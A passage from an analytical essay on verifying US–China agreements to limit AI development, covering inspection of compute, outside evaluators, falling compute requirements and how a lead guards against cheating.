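| Limit on the speed of progress | Compute used for research, and the ability of unreleased models | Better methods need less compute |
| Full pause | Nobody is training a more capable model anywhere | One hidden project could break the agreement |

Even the least restrictive agreement would be hard to verify completely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. A ban aimed at terrorists would be more robust, because each government wants to keep such weapons from them whatever the other does. For it to work, though, China might have to stop its companies from releasing the parameters of their most capable models, which would undermine their strategy of giving models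 away.

American officials can download China's open-weight models and test them without its permission, as CAISI already does. China can't do the same with Anthropic's or OpenAI's private models, so an agreement on common tests would require the US to open up more than its negotiators might expect.

A limit on speed needs much closer inspection. Satellites could count missile silos for SALT, and they can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the company. Amodei calls the outside evaluators in his plan the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They could check a training run at Anthropic or Alibaba, but not a secret government project elsewhere. They would also see valuable methods, so neither government is likely to admit evaluators chosen by the other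 without strict limits on what information they can take away.

Limits on compute also weaken with time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every eight months, the requirement falls to a hundredth in about four and a half years. A site too small to matter when the agreement is signed could then have enough compute to break it. A pause on research might slow this improvement, but inspectors can check chips much more easily than research.

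A lead helps in one way, by giving the leader some protection against cheating. Suppose both countries stop AI development while the US is seven months ahead, China secretly resumes at full speed, and inspectors take four months to notice. The US is still three months ahead. If the US cheats for the same four months instead, China falls 11 months behind. The US can therefore accept weaker inspection than China can, if it knows the size of its lead. An agreement that satisfied the US might still look unsafe to China, and the Chinese government has particular reason to want access to the unreleased models that American companies most want to hide.
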